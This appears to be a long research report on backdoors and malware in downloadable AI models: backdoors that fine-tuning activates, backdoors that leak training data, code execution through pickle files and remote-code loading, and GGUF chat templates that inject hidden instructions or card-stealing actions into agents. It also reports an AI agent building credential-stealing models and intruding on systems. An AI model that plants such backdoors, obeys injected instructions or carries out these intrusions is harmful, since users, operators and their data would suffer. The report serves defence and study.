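| Harmful answers, untouched Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4 | 11.0 | 42.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 |
| Harmful answers, attacked Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1 | 55.5 | 89.9 | 94.7 | 92.1 |

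Advertising almost never appeared after training on AlpacaGPT4, a dataset of ordinary requests and answers. Training on it directly teaches the model to answer such requests without an advertisement, whereas training on maths problems leaves the planted behaviour largely intact. A third version of the attack, which made models refuse harmless requests, followed the same pattern. The attacked Llama-3.2-1B refused 25.2% of these requests after maths training but only 2.0% after training on AlpacaGPT4.

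AlpacaGPT4 gave much less protection against harmful answers. On the attacked Llama-3.2-1B, the share of harmful answers rose from 14.2% to 51.5%. One likely reason is that examples of helpful answers to ordinary requests do little to teach a model when to refuse.

Gloaguen and colleagues describe FAB as highly robust to the user's choices, but their figures show large exceptions. They tested this using the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B and three of the datasets. Full fine-tuning produced advertising in 12.7% to 43.6% of answers on average, while LoRA, which many people use in practice, produced it in 0.2% to 8.8%. With three other learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, the range was 0.2% to 4.8%. However, training for five times as long still left advertising in 8.2% to 31.1% of answers.

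FAB can also be combined with an ordinary trigger. In one test, fine-tuning activated a backdoor that inserted the brand name only when the prompt contained a chosen keyword. After fine-tuning, the name appeared in 40.1% to 68.1% of answers with the keyword and at most 0.4% without it. A user who carefully tested the fine-tuned model could therefore still miss the backdoor.

Fine-tuning may activate an attack designed for other changes. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) prepared models to become harmful after quantization, merging or pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. They tested four models with 13 methods and three planted behaviours, and the planted behaviour appeared in at least 20% of cases in 137 of the 156 combinations. In a preliminary experiment, harmless fine-tuning could also activate the behaviour. Zhan and colleagues suggest that their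 attack makes a model sensitive to weight changes in general.

### Why sabotage is hard to prove

Fine-tuning on harmless data also makes models without a backdoor less safe. Gloaguen and colleagues credit this finding to Qi and colleagues (2024) and confirmed it in their own control tests. Llama-3.2-3B gave harmful answers to 4.4% of harmful requests as Meta released it, and to 42.7% after fine-tuning on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming exercises.

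If a downloaded model answers half of all harmful requests after fine-tuning, the user cannot tell from this figure whether someone planted the weakness, because ordinary fine-tuning can also erode a model's refusals. The best check is to fine-tune the untouched original on the same data with the same settings. For Llama-3.2-3B and the maths data, the original would answer 24.2% of harmful requests and the attacked version 94.7%, a gap that ordinary erosion does not explain.

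The user may not have an untouched original to compare the model with. If the attacker is the model's first publisher, no clean version exists. If the attacker publishes a specialised version of a well-known model, the user can compare it with the base, but an honest specialised version would also differ from the base. The large differences in safety between published versions of Llama-3.2-1B show how much refusals can change without any known attack. A clear gap after fine-tuning is therefore evidence that a model is fragile, but it does not prove that someone made it fragile on purpose.

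The evidence is clearer for advertising. Models without the backdoor mentioned McDonald's in at most 0.1% of answers, both before and after training, so a rate of 65.3% is very unlikely to be an accident.

Lower benchmark scores are weak evidence of a backdoor. Backdooring Llama-3.2-3B to produce harmful answers reduced its score on HumanEval's programming problems from 56.7% to 42.7% and its score on maths problems from 68.5% to 56.4%, but raised its score on ARC's science questions from 67.9% to 74.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause losses just as large. When Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the original Llama-3.2-3B on CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset, its HumanEval score fell from 56.7% to 34.8%.

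An attacker can also compensate for such losses by making the model better at something else. Gloaguen and colleagues prepared a version of Llama-3.2-3B that scored 48% on a test of Galician, a language that most models handle poorly, compared with 42% for the ordinary version. This would have given someone looking for a Galician model a good reason to choose it. After a user's fine-tuning on medical questions, the prepared version inserted the brand name in 92.3% of answers.

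### Larger models and agents

Gloaguen and colleagues tested FAB only on models with up to about three billion weights because simulating the user's fine-tuning takes a lot of computing power. Lee and colleagues have since applied it to larger models. After the same maths training, the share of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 9.5% in a clean Qwen3-4B and from 0% to 61.5% in the attacked version. In an attacked OLMo-3-7B, it rose from 0% to 82.5%.

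Further training did not remove the behaviour. Lee and colleagues then trained the attacked Qwen3-4B on medical questions, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 61.5% to 64.5%. After they trained it on programming as well, the rate rose to 73.0%.

They also adapted the attack to agents. An agent using Granite-4.2-8B, an IBM model with eight billion weights, took harmful actions in 0.3% of test cases before fine-tuning and 97.3% after fine-tuning on harmless examples of tool use. The tests covered cybercrime, disinformation and fraud, and the same fine-tuning activated all three. The rate of harmful actions for Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that operates a computer by looking at the screen, rose from 9.6% to 87.9%. Its planted behaviours included entering personal information on phishing pages.

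The attack also caused harm in situations it had not targeted. On a separate agent benchmark, Granite's rate of harmful actions rose from 26.0% before fine-tuning to 83.0% after. A careful tester might have looked more closely after seeing the initial rate, although an agent that had not been attacked could also have failed some of these tests.

### Testing and protecting a model during fine-tuning

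The most direct precaution is to repeat safety tests after fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues found that FAB's planted behaviour appeared within a few hundred training steps, so a user can check for it early. They also suggest a test that takes less compute, which is to quantize the model or add noise to its weights before any fine-tuning and see whether the behaviour appears. The attacked Llama-3.2-1B mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers in full precision and 91.8% after 4-bit quantization, although 8-bit quantization had almost no effect. Adding enough random noise to the weights raised the rate to 99.1%. These tests reveal a behaviour only if the tester thinks to measure it, and they could still miss one that depends on a keyword in the prompt.

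Lee and colleagues propose LookAhead Defense, which works during fine-tuning. An attacker using FAB has to make the published model behave safely, so the defender can use that behaviour as a standard, even without a clean copy of the model. The method first records how the downloaded model responds to 50 harmful requests. The model also writes a harmless version of each request. For example, a request to install software from an untrusted link becomes a request to open the official download page.

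Before each training step, LookAhead estimates how the step would affect these responses. It adds a penalty only if the step would make the model less likely to refuse the harmful request or more likely to refuse the harmless one. The penalty steers training away from that change.

With LookAhead, the three chat models attacked with FAB gave harmful answers to at most 2.0% of requests, compared with up to 92.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Mixing the same 50 examples into the training data worked just as well against the attack, but the models refused 20% to 56% of harmless requests in a test of excessive caution, compared with 2.0% to 7.6% with LookAhead. The advantage was less clear for agents. Averaged over two benchmarks, Granite took harmful actions in 13.0% of cases with LookAhead and 13.4% with the simple mixture, although it kept slightly more of its ability to use tools with LookAhead.

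LookAhead also reduced the success rate of the sleeper-style backdoors to between 0% and 6.0%, whereas ordinary maths training had left them intact. This is consistent with the earlier failure of safety training in *Sleeper Agents*, because the backdoors were different. Those that Lee and colleagues tested made models comply with harmful requests, which is what LookAhead trains against, while the one in *Sleeper Agents* inserted flaws into code that the user had a legitimate reason to request. LookAhead would probably not work against a backdoor that inserts an advertisement into an otherwise normal answer, since that does not involve complying with a harmful request either.

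### Stealing the data used for fine-tuning

A backdoored base model can also leak the data that someone later fine-tunes it on. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which a publisher trains a model to repeat questions from its training data when given a secret instruction. If a company then fine-tunes this model on private data and offers the result as a public chatbot, the publisher can send the chatbot the secret instruction and receive questions from the company's data, without any access to the weights.

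These questions can be more valuable than the answers. A competitor with a good set of questions can get new answers from another model or from human experts, but a competitor without the questions cannot easily reconstruct them. The questions may also contain confidential details about a company or its customers.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, using 5,000 private examples for each fine-tuning run. With no advance knowledge of the data, they recovered up to 76.3% of the questions in it word for word. When they knew which words the questions began with, they recovered up to 94.9%. Larger models generally leaked more. Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.3% on MMLU with and without the backdoor, so this test of general ability did not reveal it.

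The attack works because several popular fine-tuning tools train the model by default to predict the user's questions as well as the answers, so the model memorises both. The memorised questions are difficult to extract because a chatbot normally writes only answers. A backdoored model has been trained to write questions on command, and it does the same with questions it learns later. In one comparison, the same instruction recovered 9.1% of the private questions from a Qwen2.5-7B without the backdoor and 39.6% from one with it.

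A company might check a downloaded model for a backdoor by asking it to repeat its training data and seeing whether it is unusually good at this. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that a reworded instruction recovered 26.7% of the questions from a backdoored model and 4.6% from a clean one. When the secret instruction was meaningless text, the same test recovered only 6.2%, too close to the clean result to raise much suspicion.

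Longer fine-tuning made the leak worse because the model learned the private questions more thoroughly. Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one example, reduced the leak but often made the model much less useful. The attack depends on the model memorising the questions. Training only on the answers would avoid this, and it requires changing only a setting in the fine-tuning software.

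## Model files that run code when loaded

Malicious code in a model file runs before the model answers any requests, with the same permissions as the program that opens the file. On a laptop it may be able to read saved passwords, and on a company's server it may find the keys to other machines. A backdoor in the model's weights, by contrast, can do harm only through what the model produces, such as insecure code or a payment to the wrong account.

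### How opening a pickle file can run a program

Serialization means writing a model to a file so that a program can load it later. Python, the usual programming language for AI, has a built-in serialization format called pickle, which the machine-learning libraries PyTorch and scikit-learn use.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the programmer saved. For a list of two weights, the instructions amount to making an empty list, adding 0.36, adding 0.14 and stopping. Python carries them out in order and keeps intermediate results in a pile, called a stack, for later instructions to use. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) count 68 kinds of instruction.

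Numbers and lists are simple to rebuild, but a model may also contain objects that the format's designers could not foresee, such as a new type of layer. Pickle handles these by letting the file specify a function and its inputs. One instruction fetches the function from a library on the user's computer, and another calls it. In a harmless file, the function might arrange a block of numbers into a matrix. An attacker can instead specify a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python calls it in the same way.

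A malicious file can still contain a complete, working model, so the user may notice nothing. Even if loading fails with an error, the harmful instruction may already have run, because Python runs each instruction as soon as it reads it. According to Ohayon and colleagues' history of the problem, Marco Slaviero demonstrated such an attack in 2011.

Other formats share pickle's weakness. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compared eight ways of saving a model and classed only safetensors as safe. Three of the other seven (Dill, Joblib and PyTorch's own format) are extensions of pickle or use it internally. The risk varies among the other four. In the attack the study describes on ONNX, a format for moving models between programs, the malicious code sits in the file's metadata, and the attacker must also trick the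 victim into loading that metadata or supply a script that loads it. Pickle attacks don't require this extra step, which may be why 95% of the malicious models that the security company JFrog had observed on Hugging Face by 2024 were pickle-based PyTorch files.

### Two malicious models that the hub's scan missed

In January 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker run commands on the victim's computer. Hugging Face's malware scanners had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs, which named the technique nullifAI, reported the models on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours.

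The two models did not imitate any popular one, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the method than a campaign. The case is therefore better evidence that a malicious file could pass the scan than that these files harmed anyone.

Hugging Face was using Picklescan, an open-source tool that checks files against a list of dangerous functions. Picklescan could not process these files properly, and Hugging Face changed it after the report. The list was also incomplete, which is harder to fix. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had found functions missing from it that could run code.

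### How file scanners classify a file

Picklescan reads the instructions in a file without running them, collects the names of the functions they would fetch, and checks these against a list of forbidden functions. Such a list can be complete only if its maintainers know every dangerous function in every Python library a user might have installed. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* calls this impossible in practice. To demonstrate the problem, the security firm uploaded a malicious file to a test repository on Hugging Face, and the scanners there failed to detect it.

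The same lists also produce false alarms, because they flag functions regardless of what a file uses them for. For example, an attacker can use `getattr`, a Python function that looks up part of an object, to reach something dangerous. But the transformers library, Hugging Face's software for loading and training language models, also uses `getattr` in the settings files it saves automatically, so a scanner that forbids the function flags all of these files. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of "unsafe" warnings on Hugging Face are false.

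Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, rejects any function that is not on its list of permitted functions. A permitted function must not run code, read or change parts of other objects, fetch further functions, or start another round of loading. Trail of Bits built the list from 3,000 pickle files in popular repositories, most of which used the same few functions. Fickling can also check each function while a file loads and stop at the first one not on the list.

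A permitted list blocks any function not on it, including new functions that are harmless as well as those that are dangerous. Ohayon and colleagues, citing the developers of a tool called PickleBall, report that PyTorch's restricted loader, which accepts little beyond weights, rejects about 15% of the pickle files on Hugging Face. PickleBall is designed to reduce such rejections by generating a separate list for each machine-learning library from that library's source code. If an attacker has already tampered with the library, the list will permit the attacker's functions too.

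Conventional antivirus software looks for known malware. ClamAV compares a file with stored signatures, and a VirusTotal lookup checks whether any of dozens of antivirus programs has flagged an identical file. Neither helps much against a malicious model that nobody has seen before.

Ohayon and colleagues' scanner, SafePickle, uses machine learning instead of a list of functions. It calculates what fraction of a file's instructions are of each kind. For example, if 10 of a file's 200 instructions call a function, the value for that kind is 0.05. A classifier then learns which mixtures are typical of malicious files. The most successful version was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. SafePickle does not need a list because it ignores which functions a file names, but it can only detect whether a file resembles those it was trained on.

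### Measured error rates

Trail of Bits reports that Fickling caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones in a test. The malicious files were made by inserting harmful instructions into clean files from Hugging Face, so the result does not show how well Fickling would detect files prepared by real attackers.

When attacks are rare, even a 1% rate of false alarms can make most warnings false. Suppose 10 of 10,000 uploaded files are malicious. A scanner with Fickling's reported accuracy would give 10 correct warnings and about 100 false ones. Users who learn from experience that most warnings are false may ignore a correct one.

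Ohayon and colleagues compared several tools on two collections of files. The first was their own and had 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, which they labelled by converting each file's instructions to readable Python code without running them. The second came from PickleBall's developers and had 255 harmless and 82 malicious files. SafePickle was trained only on the first collection.

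| Tool | Malicious files caught, first collection (%) | Harmless files passed, first collection (%) | Malicious files caught, PickleBall collection (%) | Harmless files passed, PickleBall collection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picklescan | 97.5 | 0.0 | 97.2 | 92.6 |
| ModelScan | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Fickling | 57.1 | 85.7 | 88.2 | 57.1 |
| ClamAV | 3.8 | 99.9 | 26.8 | 99.2 |
| VirusTotal | 7.7 | 99.8 | 7.7 | 92.8 |
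| PickleBall | not tested | not tested | 100.0 | 79.8 |
| SafePickle (random forest) | 87.5 | 96.9 | 93.0 | 60.8 |

ModelScan, another scanner that Hugging Face uses, flagged every malicious file but also every harmless one, so its verdicts did not distinguish between them. This was partly because Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue it reported as a verdict of "malicious". Picklescan flagged every harmless file in one collection but only 7.4% of those in the other, which suggests that its false-alarm rate depends mostly on which harmless files are tested.

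Fickling did much worse here than in its developers' test, but the comparison is unreliable. Its F1 score on the first collection was 62.75, which is consistent with the two rates in the table only if Fickling classified fewer than two harmless files for every malicious one. The collection has eight harmless files for every malicious one, so Fickling seems to have failed to process most of the harmless files. Ohayon and colleagues also describe the Fickling they tested as issuing rule-based warnings, so they may not have used the permitted list.

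SafePickle scores best on the first collection, with a reported F1 of 90.01. Its rates there match a test set of 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which it missed two malicious files and wrongly flagged four harmless ones. Those counts give an F1 of 82.4 for detecting malicious files, the measure the paper uses for the other scanners. The published 90.01 is the average of this and a second score for recognising harmless files. SafePickle still scores higher than the other scanners, but by less than the paper suggests. With only 16 malicious files, one more miss would have lowered its detection rate by six points.

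On the PickleBall collection, SafePickle flagged 39% of harmless files. The paper gives its learned classifier an F1 of 81.22 on these files from an unfamiliar source, above PickleBall's 76.09 but below the 86.79 of Picklescan's simple forbidden list. The 81.22 seems too high, because with 82 malicious and 255 harmless files, the rates in the table give an F1 of about 59. Either the paper defines the score differently for SafePickle or one of the figures is wrong.

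SafePickle's advantage was clearer on files that attackers or researchers had designed to get past scanners. It caught all nine evasive files that Ohayon and colleagues rebuilt from earlier research, while the established scanners failed on most of them. It also caught all five real malicious files in a separate test, four of which came from the nullifAI incident. Picklescan and ModelScan each caught four, Fickling caught one, and ClamAV and VirusTotal caught none. Hugging Face's scanners had originally labelled the file from outside the nullifAI incident safe, so it was probably the one Picklescan missed. If so, Picklescan caught all four nullifAI files, and the changes made after the incident worked on the files that prompted them.

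Ohayon and colleagues have published their data but not their code, which is proprietary. They leave open how well SafePickle would work against attackers who adapt to it.

### A format that holds only numbers

Safetensors, which Hugging Face created to replace pickle, avoids the problem that scanners try to detect. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, size, number type and starting position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the weights themselves, stored as numbers. If the list includes a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers, the program loading the file copies the matrix's 33.6 million bytes into memory. The format has no way to specify a function for the program to call.

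Pickle is still common. Ohayon and colleagues report that over two recent quarters, users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files and about 900,000 safetensors files to Hugging Face, so pickle made up about 59% of the combined total. These counts probably include the small settings files that transformers saves with pickle, and so overstate how many publishers choose pickle for their weights. They also do not measure which files people download.

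Pickle remains in use partly because it is convenient. A pickle file can hold an entire model, including its architecture, which is the arrangement of layers and calculations that uses the weights to produce answers. A safetensors file holds only the weights, so if the user's software does not already include the architecture, it usually comes from Python code in the same repository.

### Code that comes with the model

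A model on a hub is a repository, or folder of files. Besides the weights, it normally contains a configuration file that lists settings such as the number of layers. This file can also specify Python files in the repository for the loading software to run. Publishers of new architectures do this so that people can try a model before the main libraries support it.

Running these files is as risky as running any other program from a stranger, even if the weights are in safetensors. Hugging Face's libraries therefore don't run them by default. If a repository needs its own code, loading stops with instructions to read the code and then reload the model with the `trust_remote_code` setting switched on. Many organisations forbid their staff to switch it on.

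The setting does not protect a user who runs a repository's script by hand. In May 2026, a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached Hugging Face's trending models list. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied the original's documentation almost word for word and included a Python loader that fetched password-stealing malware on Windows computers. It had more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it, but the number of infected computers is unknown because a victim also had to run the loader or a script that started it.

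### When a refusal did not work

In 2026 researchers found several flaws that let a repository's code run even when the user had left `trust_remote_code` off. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the most widely reported one. The transformers library copied settings from a model's configuration file without checking whether a publisher should be able to control them. One of those settings could make the library download and run code from another repository while the model loaded normally, with no warning.

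Pluto Security reported the flaw in February, and Hugging Face fixed it on 4 March in version 5.3.0. The flaw became public three months later, on 4 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026). The vulnerable versions had about 232 million downloads between the first vulnerable release, in August 2025, and the fix. That figure overstates the exposure, because the attack also required an optional package called kernels, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Pluto Security argues that this requirement concentrated the risk, since kernels is most common on servers with graphics processors, which often hold valuable data and credentials. Automated systems may install the same package many times, so neither figure shows how many people installed the software.

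Nearly three months after the fix was released, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads. Pluto Security blames the slow uptake on a release note that gave the change little prominence.

The diffusers library, which runs image, video and audio generators and has about seven million downloads a month, had a different flaw. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger* that the library first checked whether a repository contained custom code, then loaded the model in a separate step that did not repeat the check. If the loading step found code that the check had missed, the library ran it without asking the user. Zaban and Shani found two ways for this to happen, and another researcher reported three more.

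One of the two flaws could be exploited only if the publisher changed the repository in the gap of about 0.3 seconds between the steps. An attacker could not have targeted a particular person this way, but some downloads of a popular model would have fallen within the gap. Hugging Face fixed both flaws in version 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, and moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zaban and Shani published their account on 27 July.

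They also found a related problem in transformers that affects users who do give permission. In some cases the library could fetch a newer version of the code than the one it had first found in the repository, and it printed a warning but still ran the code. Someone who had reviewed a harmless version could therefore run a harmful one, because the permission applied to the repository and not to particular files. Users can prevent this by specifying the exact version they reviewed.

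OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw in transformers. In version 5.2.0, a repository for one type of image-matching model could run its own code even if the user had refused permission. CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a less severe flaw. Versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for permission, but still needed permission to run it.

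Hugging Face's own systems had a comparable weakness. *FaceHugger*, the company's account, reports that in July 2026 a malicious dataset ran code on one of the machines that processed it, and that the intruder then collected credentials and entered several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, whose safeguards it had reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models.

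### Credential-stealing models from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published a credential-stealing program that looked like a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises an investigation by JFrog, which concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent ran on ARTEX, a framework for AI-driven hacking, and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog could not identify the person directing it.

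The repository could run its code in three ways. Its configuration pointed to malicious Python files, two pickle files contained the same code, and its chat template, the short program that formats a conversation for the model, contained code meant to escape the restricted environment in which such templates run. Current software blocks all three by default. The Python files run only if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`, PyTorch has used its restricted pickle loader by default since version 2.6, and transformers runs chat templates in a restricted environment. But some servers run chat templates without that restriction, and many users turn on `trust_remote_code` to make a model work.

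Once running, the code collected passwords and access keys from the computer's settings and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company that watches for connections to unfamiliar servers might not have noticed the upload, because its machines regularly contact Hugging Face.

The code first ran on the agent's own machine, fourteen seconds after the upload, and published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and list of tasks. JFrog identified ARTEX from this information.

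Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, named after Mistral-7B. It contained configuration and code but no weights, so a pickle scanner had no pickle file to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim.

Others can still use the ARTEX framework, although GitHub removed it. *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control consoles exposed on the internet, most of which first appeared after the removal. The figure does not show how many of the consoles' operators target model hubs.

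Scanners and loaders can both fail, so some precautions limit what malicious code can do once it runs. In *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026), Jeremy Powell, head of security at the software company Sumo Logic, recommends restricting outgoing connections, separating parts of the network and handling credentials carefully. For the November attack, ThreatRoundup recommends a narrower rule that lets servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. The code would still have run and found the keys, but it could not have sent them to the attacker's repository.

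## Instructions and programs hidden in GGUF files

Opening a GGUF file does not call functions chosen by its publisher, so the format avoids pickle's main weakness. But the file also contains the model's chat template, which anyone who republishes the file can change. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories in April 2026.

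### The layout of the file

A GGUF file begins with a short header, followed by the metadata, a table of named settings that includes the chat template. A second table lists the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that hold its weights, and gives the position of each. After some padding, the weights fill the rest of the file.

Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that programs such as llama.cpp and LM Studio read only the parts of the file that the header and tables point to. If the weights start at byte 10 million and take up 5 billion bytes, the program stops reading at byte 5.01 billion, even if the file is longer. Data after that point doesn't affect the model's answers, and the user gets no warning that it is there. The safetensors loader is stricter and rejects a file unless the listed tensors fill it exactly.

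### How a template can change every answer

A language model takes one continuous text as input. Before each reply, the chat template assembles this text from the conversation and labels the user's messages and the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. Developers train models to prioritize the system prompt.

A changed template can add an instruction to the model's input. If a user asks how to make pancakes, for example, the model might receive the question with an instruction to recommend a certain brand of flour. The chat window would show only the question and the answer.

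Fogel and colleagues describe the attack with a simple formula. Let θ be the model's weights, m the conversation and T the developer's template, so that the model normally reads T(m). The attacker publishes the same θ with a different template, T′:

T′(m) = hidden instruction + T(m), if the user's latest message contains the trigger

T′(m) = T(m), if it does not

The developer's tests used θ with T, so they do not show what θ does with T′. Comparing the file's weights with the developer's would not reveal the attack either, because the weights are identical. The attacker needs no training data or computing power, only the ability to edit and upload a file.

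A template's normal function is to add text to a conversation, and it can do this without escaping the restricted environment in which it runs. In 2024 a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a tool for running GGUF models from Python, let templates run code on the user's computer. Fixing that flaw did not stop templates from adding text.

Models in other formats have chat templates too, usually in a separate file that is easier to open and read.

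### Tests on eighteen models

Fogel (2025) described poisoned GGUF templates in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, a post published by the security company Pillar Security in July. Fogel and colleagues then tested the attack on 18 models of 1 to 72 billion weights from seven families. They ran each model with the original and the changed template, and with and without the trigger.

In one test, the hidden instruction was to answer factual questions with plausible errors. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the trigger was present. Either the trigger or the changed template alone moved accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points on average. The errors were hard to spot. For example, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood, but with the changed template and the trigger it answered medicine.

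In another test, the instruction was to include a link chosen by the attacker. The models did so in 90% of cases when the link was visible, 81% when it was in a part of the answer that a web page would not display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included the link without the trigger. Larger models included encoded links most often, which suggests that a model's skill at following instructions can make it easier to attack.

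Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three of the models, running them in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates in the other three programs differed from those in llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. All four programs apply the template before the model runs, so switching programs does not protect a user who keeps the same template.

Results with AI agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, agents achieved the attacker's goal in 68.9% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B and 60.9% with Mistral-8B, but only 19.2% with Qwen3-8B. Qwen often concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning. Without the trigger, the rate was at most 0.8% for all three.

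Fogel and colleagues say the attack bypassed every defence they tested, but on a second benchmark, adding instructions to the prompt reduced the attack success rate with Mistral-8B from 83.0% to 36.2%. This defence also stopped the agent from completing any of its ordinary tasks, which made it impractical.

Researchers gave a shopping agent a modified template that activated when the agent reached a payment form. In all four trials with the trigger, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. The poisoned files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans.

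Researchers had not yet found such an attack in public use. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a survey for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson examined templates from about 156,000 GGUF models listed on Hugging Face in January 2026. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson inspected roughly 50 templates and found none malicious.

### The November 2026 scan

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes through the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. They included 226,310 GGUF repositories with 2.56 petabytes of weights, according to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), a Japanese summary of the findings. The scan read only the beginning and end of each GGUF file and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. After Düzgün checked the results by hand and removed security tests and research samples,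 five malicious models remained, from two accounts that used different methods.

The first account, Mir2k, was created on 22 November. It uploaded two models that day and on 24 November, each with a Windows program stored after the last tensor. The program, called ollie, gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It can steal passwords saved in browsers, record keystrokes and the webcam, and mine cryptocurrency. The program is 11.47 megabytes, about 0.2% of a 5-gigabyte model file, so it would not make the file's size look suspicious.

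At first both models had their original templates, and nothing in the files prompted users to start the hidden program. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the account replaced the templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. The new templates instructed the model to begin every answer with a command. If a user copied the command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

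The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model aimed at people working in security. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template added a false system instruction to download and run a script. The files themselves contained no hidden program. The attack targeted AI agents with access to PowerShell, so it could succeed without the user copying anything. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its effects are unknown.

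Both accounts advertised their models as "uncensored" or "abliterated", meaning that someone had removed the refusals. These labels are a poor way to identify an attack because so many models have them. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that more than 6,500 models on the site had such tags in July 2026. The labels do mean that the file probably did not come from the original developer.

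Mir2k also created twelve empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B. Local Model Watch notes that the account may have been preparing to publish malicious files when those models came out.

### Why 2,428 downloads are not 2,428 victims

By 27 November, people and automated systems had downloaded the five models 2,428 times. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the article notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. One person may download several versions of a model, or the same version on several machines.

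Downloading or loading the files did not infect a computer. The Mir2k attack required a Windows user to have a copy with the new template and run the command that the model printed. The timdedid attack required an agent to obey the false instruction and have permission to run the script. The low success rate with Qwen3-8B on AgentDojo shows that an agent is far from certain to obey. Nobody has published a count of infected computers.

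Many downloaded copies of the two Mir2k models probably lacked the new template. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that copies downloaded before 26 November contain the program but not the instruction that leads users to start it. The two models had 1,946 downloads by 27 November. At least 1,020 of these predated the 26 November scan, because downloads of all five models together rose by only 926 between the scan and the next day.

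### What happened to the repositories

Accounts of the aftermath differ, partly because they describe different days. Düzgün found all five repositories still online on 27 November, and ThreatRoundup repeated this on 2 December without mentioning a removal. Faisal reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five for breaching its content policy, and that the download count had reached 2,807. The German site KIberblick also found them disabled when it checked Hugging Face's API the next day (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). Local Model Watch still labelled Düzgün's findings unconfirmed on 29 November because it had no official statement from Hugging Face. The two direct reports of the removal agree, so the repositories were very probably offline by 28 November.

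On 29 November, after the removal, one of the timdedid models was still available from Ollama's library, where it had 173 downloads. KIberblick found that the file's digital fingerprint exactly matched the one Düzgün had published. People who had already downloaded any of the models also still had the files.

### Checking the template and the end of the file

Ordinary malware scans were poorly suited to these files. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes, while a model with nine billion weights takes up about 4.5 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. One copy of the program was compressed, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognises. The other copy was followed by filler data, which hid it from scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. Faisal reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the files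 in Düzgün's tests.

A more reliable check is to calculate where the last tensor ends and compare that with the file's length. In the earlier example, the weights end at byte 5.01 billion, so if the file has another 11.47 million bytes, they hold something other than the model. This check would have caught both Mir2k models on the day they were uploaded, when their templates were still clean. It would have missed the timdedid models, which had no extra program. It can also miss data hidden elsewhere in a file. Düzgün showed in laboratory tests that padding and some quantized blocks can hold such data.

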